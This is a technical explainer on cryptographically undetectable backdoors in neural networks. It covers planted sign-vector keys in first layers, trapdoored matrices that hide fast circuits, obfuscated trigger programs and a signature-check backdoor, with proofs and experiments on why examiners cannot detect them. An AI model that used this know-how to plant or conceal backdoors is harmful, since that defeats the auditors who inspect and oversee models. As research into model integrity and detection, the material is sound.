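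To use the key, its holder adds $z$ to an input. The first layer's output changes by $Az$, which is almost zero, and the later layers can't magnify the change much, so the network gives nearly the same output for $x+z$ as for $x$, even though adding $z$ should alter it. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues do the opposite, making a small change to the input alter the answer. But the key-holder has little choice over the new input here, since they can only add or subtract multiples of one fixed noise pattern.

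### Why honest matrices look the same

The planted matrix is Gaussian apart from having a small product with a random $z$, but its distribution differs from the honest one because the procedure can produce the same matrix from different choices of $z$. Let $N(A)$ be the number of sign vectors whose product with every row of $A$ is at most $\kappa\sqrt n$ in absolute value. The procedure can produce $A$ from any of these vectors, so the planted density of $A$ is its honest density multiplied by $N(A)/\mathbb E[N]$. A matrix with twice the average number of such vectors therefore has twice its honest density, and a matrix with none is never produced.

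The statistical distance between the two distributions is half the average of $|N(A)/\mathbb E[N]-1|$, which is zero if $N(A)$ is the same for every matrix. The proof therefore has to show that $N(A)$ is rarely far from its average.

In the example, a given sign vector has a 1 in 512 chance of having a small enough product with one honest row, so its chance of doing so with all 100 rows is $2^{-900}$. There are $2^{1000}$ sign vectors, so an honest matrix has about $2^{100}$ that qualify on average. That average could still come from a few matrices with enormous numbers of them and the rest with none. To rule this out, Bogdanov and colleagues compute the average of $N^2$, where $N$ is the number of qualifying sign vectors and $N^2$ counts pairs of them.

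If the two vectors in a pair qualified independently, the average of $N^2$ would equal the square of the average of $N$. They are slightly dependent, because two vectors that agree in more than half of their positions have correlated products with each row. If the correlation is $\rho$, the chance that both vectors qualify is at most $(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}$ times what it would be under independence. For two random sign vectors, $\rho$ is about 0.03 and this factor is about 1.05. The factor is far larger for nearly identical vectors, but such pairs are too rare to affect the average much. Averaged over all pairs, the factor is about $1/\sqrt{1-m/n}=1.054$, so $N$ typically varies by about 23% from one matrix to another.

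The paper's general bound on the statistical distance is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. With $n = 1{,}000$ inputs and $m = 100$ rows, that is about 0.3 before constants. At this size, the 23% variation gives a tighter bound of about 0.12.

Checking whether the sum of the squared weights is low comes close to that limit. Planting removes almost all of each row's component along $z$, which lowers the row's average sum of squares from 1,000 to about 999. Over the whole matrix, the average sum falls from 100,000 to about 99,900, with a standard deviation of 447 in both cases. This gives the test an advantage of about 0.09.

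That is a weak test, but 0.09 is very large by cryptographic standards, and it falls slowly as the network gets wider. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 800 inputs per row. The paper's definition of undetectability requires only that the distance tend to zero as the network grows, while cryptographers usually require it to be negligible. If a provider planted vectors in 100 independent models of the example's size, an examiner who saw all of them would have an advantage of about 0.74.

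### Hidden knowledge and hidden simplicity

Someone who knows $z$ can describe each row in fewer bits, by the same method as with the pancakes. At the smallest $\kappa$ for which honest matrices have even one such vector on average, this saves 10 bits per row, or 1,000 bits over 100 rows. Writing down $z$ takes 1,000 bits, one per sign, so the net saving is zero. At the slightly larger $\kappa$ in the example, knowing $z$ saves 900 bits over the 100 rows, which is less than the 1,000 bits needed to write it down.

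The two amounts are linked. If a random sign vector has probability $q$ of fitting one row, the average number of vectors that fit the whole matrix is

$$\mathbb E[N]=2^nq^m=2^{\,n-m\log_2(1/q)},$$

where $n$ is the cost of the key in bits and $m\log_2(1/q)$ is the saving. Honest matrices commonly contain such vectors only if the key costs at least as much as it saves. The pancake key saves far more than it costs, which is why honest layers practically never fit one.

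The same limit applies to anything planted with a small statistical distance, because honest random weights almost never have a description much shorter than the file. For example, if the distribution of planted files is within statistical distance 0.12 of the honest distribution, at most about 12% of planted files can be shortened by 50 bits, whatever code is used.

The seed and the pancakes hide simplicity, but the matrix in this construction is as complex as it looks, and an examiner who estimates its description length at the full size of the file is right. The provider knows a planted vector that others can't work out. Even an examiner with unlimited time, who could list all of the roughly $2^{100}$ qualifying vectors, would find about as many in an honest matrix and couldn't tell which one the provider chose.

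### How much the key is worth

For this construction, the backdoor strength is the smallest distance between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with different inputs, divided by the largest that adding the key ever produces. The theorem that Bogdanov and colleagues prove puts it at no less than about

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the distortion of the later layers, their greatest stretching factor divided by their smallest.

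The exponential is large enough to matter only when there are many inputs per row. With 1,000 inputs and 100 rows, the formula gives about 3 before distortion. A single leaky ReLU layer with slope 0.01 can distort distances by a factor of 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this size. With 10,000 inputs and 100 rows, the formula gives about $10^{27}$, which remains large even after the distortion from several such layers.

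With one row, an outsider looking for a good $z$ has to split $n$ random numbers into two piles with nearly equal sums. There are splits whose difference is around $2^{-n}$. The best known efficient method, by Karmarkar and Karp, repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference and reaches only $2^{-c\log^2 n}$ for some constant $c$. With many rows, suitable sign vectors exist for $\kappa$ down to about $2^{-n/m}$, or 0.001 in the example, while the best efficient algorithms reach about $\sqrt{m/n}$, or 0.3.

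Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, proved that no efficient algorithm does much better unless standard lattice problems are easy. Their proof turns a solver for the sign-vector problem into a method for finding short vectors in any lattice:

1. Draw many Gaussian points, spread widely enough that their positions within the lattice's repeating cell are almost uniformly random. Written as fractions of the basis vectors, these positions form a random matrix, whatever the lattice.
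2. Ask the solver for signs that make the columns of this matrix nearly cancel.
3. Add up the original Gaussian points with the same signs. The sum lies close to a lattice point, and the small remainder from step 2 shows exactly which one.
4. That lattice point is closer to the origin than the basis vectors were, so repeating the process produces shorter and shorter vectors.

The assumption is that, for every polynomial approximation factor, at least one of three problems takes more than polynomial time on the hardest lattices: finding a full set of short independent vectors, estimating how far a point can be from the lattice, or finding a lattice point reasonably near a given one. In their abstract, Bogdanov and colleagues assume that learning with errors is hard, which is enough because anyone who could find these vectors could also tell noisy equations from random ones. *Adaptive Robustness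 of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for the same gap when the entries can be any whole numbers up to a bound $B$.

These results concern honest matrices, but an outsider faces a planted one. A statistical distance of 0.1 would still allow an outsider to succeed on 5% of planted matrices and on no honest ones. The proof therefore uses a stricter measure of difference, the Rényi divergence. Here it is the logarithm of the 1.054 computed above. This value implies that anyone who succeeds on 5% of planted matrices also succeeds on at least 0.24% of honest ones, which the lattice assumption rules out for large networks.

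Vafa and Vaikuntanathan prove their near-optimal bound only for matrices with polynomially more inputs than rows, and they leave open what happens when the ratio stays fixed as the network grows. The key gives no advantage over an outsider with unlimited computing power, who can try all $2^n$ sign vectors and find one as good as the key.

### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues first tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network's first layer had 256 rows and 784 inputs. The network produced embeddings, which are lists of numbers that should be close together for similar images. They chose embeddings because a classifier with ten outputs would need a later layer that compresses, which the second condition does not allow.

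A linear classifier on top of the embeddings labelled about 89% of test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. To make the effect visible, the team made the images greyer so that the pixel values would stay within range, then added an enlarged copy of $z$. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% on the greyer images. The embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its altered version than to that of a different ankle boot.

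The statistical distance at this size was left for future work. There are only about three inputs per row, so the theorem's bound on strength is below one, and the sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16. The experiment shows that a network meeting the three conditions can learn a modest task and that the key works on that network.

A second experiment compared the planted vector with vectors that outsiders can find using three algorithms, in a single layer with 100 inputs. The first algorithm picks the shortest column of the matrix, which amounts to changing a single input by one. The other two, KernelRound and Cool, come from the 2025 paper. KernelRound takes a vector that the matrix maps to zero and rounds every entry to its sign. The table gives the length of $Az$ for each vector, so smaller is better. The results for KernelRound and Cool are the best of 100 runs each.

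| Rows | Planted vector | Shortest column | Cool | KernelRound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\cdot10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The key beats the best of the three by a factor of 200 to 400 million, which the researchers round to $10^9$.

But these matrices are not statistically close to honest ones. Each row's product with $z$ is about $10^{-10}$ of its usual size, which saves about 33 bits per row. Ten rows save about 335 bits and thirty rows about 1,000, more than the 100 bits needed to write the key. An honest matrix with ten rows would contain such a vector with probability below $2^{-230}$. At these settings the construction does hide simplicity, but as with the pancakes, at best only from examiners with limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that the matrices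 are not statistically close here, and they call computational indistinguishability plausible but do not prove it.

The obvious attack is lattice reduction, because the LLL algorithm recovers the planted vector if $\kappa$ is small enough. In tests with up to 50 inputs, and ten inputs for every three rows, LLL failed as long as $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. For 30 rows that boundary is $10^{-10}$, about the value in the table. The researchers expect rounding errors to make LLL fail beyond 50 inputs whatever the value of $\kappa$, but LLL can avoid these errors by running on exact integers, which takes more computation. They also ran a standard test of normality on each row of a planted matrix and found nothing unusual, but like the tests on the pancake network, it doesn't search for a hidden direction.

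### The vector as proof of ownership

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a trainer could also use the vector to prove that a model is theirs. The trainer publishes $z$, and anyone can check that the model's outputs on $z$ and on the all-zero input are unusually close. This takes two queries and no access to the weights. Under the lattice assumption, nobody else can produce such a vector from the finished model, even with all its weights.

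Once the trainer has published $z$, anyone can use it to make the same claim. To let the trainer prove ownership many times, the researchers propose zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that somebody knows a secret without revealing it. They expect these proofs to be practical because the check is simple.

The vector depends only on the first layer, which training does not change, so it would survive if someone copied the model and retrained the later layers. The original provider could also pass the check on a new model if another developer took only the first layer and trained everything after it from scratch. A valid $z$ is therefore evidence of who drew the random numbers, but not of who did the rest of the training.

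## Matrices that look random but multiply quickly

A single pancake key shortens the description of a layer by well under 1%, and someone with the key must still multiply every weight by an input to run the layer. Other constructions hide far more structure. A layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs multiplies an $n\times n$ weight matrix $M$ by a vector $v$, which takes about $n^2$ multiplications if $M$ has no structure to exploit. A trapdoored matrix also looks random, but anyone with its key can compute $Mv$ in far fewer steps.

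Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2025), in *Improving Algorithmic Efficiency using Cryptography*, define such matrices through a procedure that generates pairs $(M,C)$. The matrix $M$ must be computationally indistinguishable from a uniformly random one. The key $C$ is a circuit, a fixed list of additions and multiplications, that must output exactly $Mv$ for every vector $v$ in far fewer than $n^2$ steps. Braverman and Newman (2025), in *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, independently arrived at the same idea. They wanted to let a weak computer hand large multiplications to a server without revealing the data.

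The circuit also describes the matrix, because running it on the vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere produces column $j$. A trapdoored matrix therefore hides both a short description and a small circuit. The seeded weight file hides only a short description, because its owner knows no faster way to multiply by it than to regenerate every entry.

Applying a single linear layer to each basis vector gives the columns of its weight matrix. The function the layer computes is therefore as complex as the weights, up to a small constant, so any simplicity hidden in the weights is also a property of the function.

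### A low-rank matrix plus sparse errors

Some matrices are easy to multiply by. If $A$ has $n$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$ has $k$ rows and $n$ columns, computing $Bv$ first and then $A(Bv)$ takes only $2nk$ multiplications. A sparse matrix, which consists mostly of zeros, takes one multiplication per non-zero entry. Neither looks random. Gaussian elimination quickly finds that the rank of $AB$ is at most $k$, and anyone can count zeros. The construction adds the two together:

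$$M=AB+E,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are uniformly random and each entry of $E$ is non-zero with probability $p$. The product fills in the zeros of $E$, and the errors in $E$ raise the rank. The entries belong to a finite field, a finite set of numbers with its own addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the whole numbers modulo 251, which fit in a byte.

The hiding relies on learning parity with noise, a variant of learning with errors in which a small share of the equations contain arbitrary errors and the rest are exact. Column $j$ of $M$ is $Ab_j+e_j$, a list of $n$ such equations whose secret is $b_j$, column $j$ of $B$. The assumption is that this column looks uniformly random even to somebody who knows $A$. A distinguisher's advantage on the whole matrix is at most $n$ times the best advantage on one column. We can prove this by replacing the columns of $M$ with uniformly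 random ones, one at a time.

One step here means multiplying a number by a constant and adding the result to another number. With $n=100{,}000$, $k=2{,}000$ and 5% errors, multiplying by $B$ and by $A$ takes 200 million steps each, and multiplying by $E$ takes 500 million. The total is 900 million steps, or 9,000 per row instead of 100,000.

The key is also a shorter description of the matrix. With entries modulo 251, $M$ takes up about 80 billion bits. $A$ and $B$ together need 3.2 billion, and an efficient code for the positions and values of the errors needs about 6.8 billion, so the key is an eighth the size of $M$. A provider who generates $A$, $B$ and the errors from a seed can describe $M$ in a few thousand bits, as with the seeded file.

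A truly random matrix almost never has a circuit this small. Each step takes about 68 bits to specify: 30 for each of the two numbers it combines and 8 for the constant. Circuits of 900 million steps can therefore compute at most $2^{61\text{ billion}}$ of the roughly $2^{80\text{ billion}}$ possible matrices. An examiner who could efficiently find any circuit of that size for a planted matrix could distinguish planted matrices from random ones, which the assumption rules out.

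The key-holder's saving depends on the field. With entries of 0 and 1, anyone can use the method of the Four Russians, which splits the columns into groups of 13, computes all 8,192 possible sums for each group once, and looks up the right sum for each row. This multiplies any binary matrix of this size by a vector with about 8,300 additions per row. A key-holder who also uses the method on $A$ and $B$ needs about 5,500, so the advantage drops from a factor of 11 to about 1.5.

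### Why the errors cannot be much sparser

Errors account for more than half of the 9,000 steps, so a provider would like fewer of them. But fewer errors would make it easier for somebody who knows $A$ to find the secret. They can pick 2,000 equations at random and, if all of them are free of errors, solve for the secret by Gaussian elimination. They can then check the result against the other equations, because the true secret satisfies 95% of them and a wrong one about 0.4%.

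With 5% errors, the chance that 2,000 equations are all correct is $0.95^{2000}$, or about $2^{-148}$. With 1% it is $2^{-29}$, and the whole attack takes around $2^{60}$ steps, which a modest computing cluster could manage. With 0.05%, or one error per 2,000 equations, more than a third of the guesses succeed. Braverman and Newman state the general rule that this attack works once $kp$ is 1 or less. Yu and Zhang's *Trapdoored Matrices* (2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, therefore requires $p$ to be well above $1/k$. The roughly $2^{148}$ guesses needed at 5% errors are only an upper limit on the security of the example, since faster attacks exist.

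The attack would invalidate the proof but not necessarily expose the matrix, because it uses $A$, which an examiner of the weights does not have. Without $A$, an examiner could look for an error-free block of 2,001 rows and 2,001 columns, which is always singular. Such a block has four million entries, so this works only if errors are about as rare as one in four million. At error rates between one in 2,000 and one in four million, the proof no longer applies, but neither of these simple attacks breaks the matrix.

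Each row takes $2k+pn$ steps. A larger $k$ allows a smaller $p$ at the same level of security, and the total is smallest when the two terms are about equal. If guessing must still take $2^{148}$ attempts, the minimum for $n=100{,}000$ is about 8,950 steps per row, so the example is close to the best choice. Smaller matrices gain much less. For $n=4{,}096$, the minimum is about 1,700 steps per row, a 2.4-fold saving.

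Vaikuntanathan and Zamir reduce the running time by recursion. They cut $A$ and $B$ into square blocks and make each block a smaller trapdoored matrix. Multiplying by $A$ and $B$ then takes less time, so $k$ can be larger, which allows a sparser $E$. If learning parity with noise resists every polynomial-time attack, the running time can be as low as $n^{1+\epsilon}$ for any constant $\epsilon>0$. If it also resists attacks that take somewhat longer than polynomial time, the running time falls to $n$ times a power of $\log n$.

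Another construction scrambles the matrix of an error-correcting code that has a fast encoder. Nobody has broken it for the Goppa codes that Robert McEliece proposed in 1978. Reed–Solomon codes have more structure for an attacker to exploit, and Sidelnikov and Shestakov broke that version in 1992.

### Many small steps

A provider can also build the matrix from a long list of simple operations. Kac's walk, which Mark Kac introduced in the 1950s as a model of colliding gas molecules, starts from the identity matrix. At each step it picks a pair of rows and an angle at random and rotates the pair by that angle. The key is the list of steps. Its holder computes $Mv$ by applying the same rotations to $v$, and each rotation changes only two entries and takes four multiplications.

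A short walk is easy to recognise because it probably leaves at least one row of the matrix untouched, with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. In a matrix with 4,096 rows, this remains likely until the walk has taken about 17,000 steps. A walk needs millions of steps to become statistically random, because the rotations in 4,096 dimensions form a space of about 8.4 million dimensions and each step contributes one angle. A shorter walk reaches only a negligible fraction of that space.

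Vaikuntanathan and Zamir conjecture that a walk of $n$ times some power of $\log n$ steps is enough to produce a matrix computationally indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation. The conjecture does not specify the power, but if we guess $n(\ln n)^2$ steps, a matrix with 4,096 rows takes about 283,000 steps. Multiplying by the matrix then takes 1.1 million multiplications instead of 16.8 million.

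Pillai, Smith and Vaikuntanathan (2026) proved two parts of this in *On the Pseudo-Mixing of Kac's Walk*. Up to logarithmic factors, $nk$ steps bring the first $k$ columns close to random, and after $nk^2$ steps no polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the matrix entries distinguishes the walk from a random rotation. Ignoring those factors, 283,000 steps would rule out any distinguishing polynomial of degree up to 8.

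The proofs therefore rule out tests that look at a few columns or compute averages of simple products of entries. They do not rule out other efficient tests, and lattice reduction can detect pancakes with very thin layers that low-degree polynomials miss. Pillai and colleagues explain that a proof covering all efficient tests should not be expected soon, because it would also prove that one-way functions exist and that P is different from NP.

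The finite-field version uses transvections, steps that each add a random multiple of one row to another. The key-holder can therefore multiply the matrix by a vector using one multiplication and one addition per step. Braverman and colleagues prove that any fixed set of $s$ entries becomes close to random after a number of steps proportional to $s+n\log n$, which is as few as possible up to a constant factor.

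But the theorem requires a field so large that each entry would need about 8 million bits, even for the smallest matrices it covers, which have 256 rows. For fields of practical size, and for tests that read the whole matrix, they conjecture that about $n(\log n)^2$ steps suffice. They expect this to hold even if the provider publishes which rows each step combined and keeps only the multipliers secret.

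They also analyse an attack in which the examiner takes a third of the columns, picks about a sixth of the rows at random, and checks whether those rows are linearly dependent, which is extremely rare in a random matrix over a large field. If the walk has not yet changed one of the chosen rows, and that row started as all zeros in those columns, the rows must be dependent. The test distinguishes walks of up to about $n\ln n$ steps from random matrices, but fails after $c\,n(\log n)^2$ steps for a large enough constant $c$ and a large enough field.

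### What carries over to real-valued weights

Ordinary neural networks compute with rounded real numbers, and as Yu and Zhang point out, the low-rank construction does not work over the reals. The matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches its principal directions, reveal the hidden structure. If the entries of $AB$ and the errors in the 100,000-row example are all Gaussian numbers of about the same size, the matrix has 2,000 singular values near 2,200, whereas the largest singular value of a truly random matrix is about 650. Numbers modulo 251 wrap around and have no meaningful size, so this test has no equivalent for them.

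A layer with 8-bit weights is an intermediate case. A provider could compute $AB+E$ modulo 251, shift the entries into the range −125 to 125, and use them as ordinary weights. Under the assumption, the weights would look random, and the provider could describe them in an eighth of their apparent length. But the small circuit computes $Mv$ only modulo 251, while a normal network adds up the products without wrapping around, so the key gives the layer's actual output only if the network also uses modular arithmetic.

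Kac's walk keeps both. A 4,096 by 4,096 layer with 32-bit weights takes up 537 million bits. Each step of the walk is described by two row numbers and an angle, which take 56 bits, so 283,000 steps take about 16 million bits, or 3% of the layer. The circuit is about 15 times smaller than one that multiplies by the weights directly, though the two outputs match only up to rounding errors.

Here the reference distribution is that of a uniformly random rotation, which some developers use for initial weights. Yu and Zhang say the walk can also produce Gaussian matrices, but don't give the details. One way is to place the singular values of a Gaussian matrix between two independent walks. This works because the rotations on either side of the singular values in a true Gaussian matrix are uniformly random. It roughly doubles the computation.

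Vaikuntanathan and Zamir come closest to putting such a matrix in a network. They propose using it as a random projection to shrink the inputs to a trained classifier, which amounts to an untrained first layer. In earlier experiments on handwritten digits and images of faces, ordinary random projections preserved the separation between classes.

The paper argues that a trapdoored matrix must perform as well as a random one, because any noticeable drop in performance would make it possible to tell the two apart. The argument requires inputs that do not depend on the secret circuit. The paper reports no experiments.

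*Maverick* (2026), a system for running language models on somebody else's server, uses a trapdoored matrix to mask a company's private weights. In the simplest form of such a scheme, the company adds a trapdoored matrix $R$ to its weight matrix $W$ and sends the sum, which looks random. For a vector $v$, the server returns $(W+R)v$, and the company subtracts $Rv$, which it can compute quickly with the key, to get $Wv$. The trapdoored matrix is not part of the model.

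None of these papers reports a network whose weights form a trapdoored matrix, so the 4,096-wide layer with a hidden circuit is an inference from the theory. That inference depends on the unproved conjecture about Kac's walk.

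## Obfuscated programs and functions whose triviality cannot be checked

Unlike a single linear layer, a deeper network can compute a function far simpler than its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a network can reproduce any circuit of logic gates without adding depth. A circuit may contain parts that never affect its output, and checking whether a given part ever affects the output can take an infeasible amount of computation.

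### A function that is constant, or almost

Suppose a program contains a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches 128 bits to 256, and a stored string $r$ of 256 bits. For each 128-bit input $x$ it computes

$$P_r(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } G(x)=r,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If someone chooses $r$ by flipping 256 coins, the program is almost certainly constant, with output 0 on every input. $G$ has at most $2^{128}$ different outputs, so the chance that a random 256-bit string is one of them is at most $2^{-128}$. If someone instead picks a seed $s$ and stores $r=G(s)$, the program outputs 1 on the trigger $s$. It almost certainly outputs 0 on every other input, because another input would have to produce the same 256 bits by coincidence.

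If the generator is secure, no efficient examiner can tell a constant program from a trigger program, even with the full code. The two differ only in the stored string, which is random in the constant program and an output of the generator in the trigger program. Anyone who has a string can write the program around it, so a fast way to tell the programs apart would also tell the generator's outputs from random strings, which would break the generator. Running the program doesn't help, since each input the examiner tries has a chance of about $2^{-128}$ of being the seed.

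The constant function is as simple as a function can be and takes only a few dozen bits to describe. The trigger function takes about 128 bits more, enough to write down $s$. The constant program nevertheless has the more complex text. Both programs contain the generator's code, but the constant program also contains 256 random bits that cannot be compressed, while the string in the trigger program can be described in 128 bits.

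Suppose the program also contains a 10-megabyte table of random numbers, which it reads only when the check succeeds. In a constant program the table is never used, and the function is still zero everywhere. In a trigger program the function has a complexity of about 80 million bits, because anyone who knew $s$ could recover the whole table from any program that computes the function. An examiner can understand every line of the code and still not know which of these functions it computes.

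For the check, the programmer needs a way to draw puzzles at random so that nearly all of them are hard, and pseudorandom generators provide one. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) consider using the puzzle of whether a logical formula has a solution. Nobody knows an efficient way to decide this for every formula, but that only means that some formulas are hard. For any particular formula with a solution, there is a trivial examiner with that solution built in.

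Revealing the seed $s$ proves that a program is not constant, but someone who generated the string by flipping coins has no comparable proof that the program is constant. A random string is expected to have no seed, so the lack of one is not the kind of unlikely regularity that would have a checkable explanation under the no-coincidence conjecture.

### Hiding which program somebody wrote

The check is visible in the code of these programs, so a cautious examiner could reject any program that contains one. Obfuscation hides the check by rewriting the program so that it computes the same function but its code is hard to understand.

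Ideally, the rewritten code would reveal nothing that people couldn't learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method achieves this for all programs. Their proof relies on functions that output a secret when the input is a program computing the same function. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can get the secret by running it on itself, but someone who can only send inputs and read outputs has no such code to send.

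They proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient randomised algorithm that turns one circuit into another and has two properties:

- The new circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
- If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable.

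The definition of indistinguishability obfuscation only compares obfuscated programs with one another, so obfuscated code need not look random. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) briefly explains an example from Barak and colleagues, a very slow obfuscator. Given a circuit, it searches all circuits of that size for those that compute the same function and outputs the first in alphabetical order. Two equivalent circuits of equal size always have the same obfuscation, so nobody can tell which one was obfuscated, even with unlimited time. But the obfuscated circuit may be easy to read. For the function that is always zero, it could be a circuit that obviously outputs zero.

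If P equaled NP, this search would be fast. Indistinguishability obfuscators would then exist but one-way functions would not, so theorems that use iO usually assume one-way functions separately.

So iO hides which implementation it started from. The survey *Indistinguishability obfuscation* calls this "pseudocanonicalization". A canonical form is a standard version shared by all equivalent objects, as when an examiner sorts a layer's neurons into a fixed order. An efficient obfuscator does not have to find a canonical form, but to an examiner with limited computing power, its outputs must look as if it had. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that efficient iO is the best possible obfuscation. Roughly, whatever people can learn from the obfuscated code, they could also learn from any other program of the same length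 for the same function.

### Padding and puncturing

This is enough to hide that a function is constant, because the programs $P_r$ already hide it. The definition covers only circuits of equal size, so the programmer first pads "return 0" with gates that have no effect until it is as long as $P_r$. The argument then has three steps:

1. Obfuscate the padded "return 0".
2. Obfuscate $P_r$ with a random $r$ instead. It almost certainly computes the same function and has the same length, so its obfuscated version is indistinguishable from that of "return 0".
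3. Replace $r$ with $G(s)$. Anyone could insert either string and run the obfuscator, so a noticeable difference would break the generator.

An obfuscated "return 0" is therefore indistinguishable from an obfuscated program with a working trigger. An honest programmer who wrote "return 0" can't prove it by showing the obfuscated code. The amount of padding limits how much can be hidden behind the trigger. If the trigger program contains a 10-megabyte table, the honest program must be padded to the same length, or the difference in size may reveal which program has the trigger.

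Many proofs about obfuscated programs also need a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function $F_K$ produces outputs that look independently random to anyone without the key $K$. It is puncturable if the owner of $K$ can make a reduced key that computes $F_K$ at every input except a chosen $x^*$, while $F_K(x^*)$ still looks random to anyone with the reduced key.

The standard construction is a tree with the 128-bit key at the root. A generator stretches the key to 256 bits, the two halves become the next level, and the same step repeats for each string at every level. Each bit of a 128-bit input determines whether to go left or right, and the string at the end of the route is the output. To puncture the key at $x^*$, its owner gives out the strings that lie one step off the route to $x^*$, one for each level. These 128 strings, 2 kilobytes in all, are enough to compute every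 other output, because every other route passes through one of them. One-way functions are enough to build this. According to *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025), the result also holds for the stronger, subexponential security that many proofs require.

With iO, a programmer can use puncturing to change a function at one input without leaving any visible sign:

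1. Start with a padded program that computes $F_K(x)$ for every $x$, and obfuscate it.
2. Replace $K$ with the key punctured at $x^*$, and store the missing output $F_K(x^*)$ separately. The function and the length are the same, so the obfuscated versions are indistinguishable.
3. Replace the stored output with a random string. Someone with only the punctured key can't notice the change, so neither can an examiner of the obfuscated program.

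The final program follows the same rule as the original except at $x^*$. Describing this exception takes another 256 bits, 128 for $x^*$ and 128 for the output. Even an examiner who knows $x^*$ and runs the program on it can't detect the exception, because the output looks as random as the others. With a trigger program, by contrast, anyone who learned $s$ could see the program output 1. This exception at a known input is the idea behind a theorem that small circuits cannot in general be defended at run time.

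### What obfuscation assumes and what it costs

For almost two decades nobody could base iO on established assumptions. The first candidate for all circuits appeared in 2013. Every construction before 2020 needed a new assumption devised for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, derived it from four problems that cryptographers had already studied for other reasons:

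- learning with errors;
- learning parity with noise over a large field, with sparse errors;
- a pseudorandom generator in which each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits;
- a version of the Diffie–Hellman problem, the basis of much public-key encryption, in groups that have an extra multiplication-like operation called a bilinear map.

They assume that each problem is subexponentially hard, meaning that attacks take at least about $2^{\lambda^c}$ steps for a security parameter $\lambda$ and some constant $c>0$. This is stronger than the usual assumption that no polynomial-time attack works.

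A large quantum computer would break the Diffie–Hellman assumption. *Candidate Obfuscation via Oblivious LWE Sampling* (Wee and Wichs, 2021) proposes a lattice-style construction that may resist quantum attacks, but its security depends on a new assumption. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) includes a 2025 candidate that also introduces a new computational problem. The assumptions behind iO are therefore less secure than those behind the seeded weight file, which needs only a good generator, and they are weakest for constructions meant to resist quantum computers.

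The resources needed to run obfuscated programs are a bigger obstacle. In an early line of constructions, the obfuscated size grew like $s^{10.92}$ for a program of size $s$, and later work reduced this to $s^5$. Ignoring constants, a program of size 1,000 would grow to about $10^{33}$ under the first bound and $10^{15}$ under the second. In *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding*, Halevi, Halevi and colleagues (2017) got a simplified version running, but only by dropping a protection against some attacks. This limited it to read-once branching programs, which read each part of the input only once.

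The usual proof that two obfuscated circuits look alike loses a factor in security that grows exponentially with the number of input bits, so the parameters must be larger to compensate. In 2022, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin removed this loss for pairs of circuits with a short proof of equivalence. Later work made the obfuscated size nearly proportional to the size of the circuit and the proof. These results don't help when $r$ is random, because nobody knows how to write a short proof that a random string has no seed.

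PSE, a cryptography group connected with the Ethereum blockchain, planned in its 2026 roadmap to obfuscate and run programs with at least 64 input bits by the third quarter of the year. It described this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". Even if PSE has succeeded, 64 bits would be too few for a secure trigger, because a large computing cluster could try all $2^{64}$ inputs. By comparison, an image of 784 pixels with 8 bits each has 6,272 input bits.

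### A signature check that anyone can read

The black-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues needs no obfuscation. They begin with a simpler version, in which the provider chooses a secret pattern of $n$ bits and the network computes $n$ yes-or-no properties of each input. If all of them match the pattern, one designated coordinate of the input determines the answer; otherwise the network answers as before. An input matches by chance with probability $2^{-n}$, but anyone who reads the network finds the pattern and can use the backdoor.

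A digital signature solves this second problem. The provider generates a private signing key and a public verification key, and puts only the verification key in the model. The backdoored model $\tilde h$ reads its input as a message $w$, a bit $y$ and a possible signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

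where $h$ is the original model. To get the answer they want, the key-holder sets $y$, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into the input. With 512-bit signatures this changes at most 513 coordinates.

The construction defeats any test that runs the model on inputs, even if the examiner chooses them in response to earlier answers. $\tilde h$ and $h$ agree unless the examiner happens to produce a valid signature, so $\tilde h$ passes accuracy tests on fresh data.

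Seeing examples of the backdoor in use doesn't help an outsider create new examples either, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. In their proof, the outsider generates a new pair of keys, puts the new verification key in the model, and signs as many examples as they like. These are just as useful as examples from the real provider, so anything the outsider could do after seeing the real examples, they could already do without them. The pancake backdoor lacks this property.

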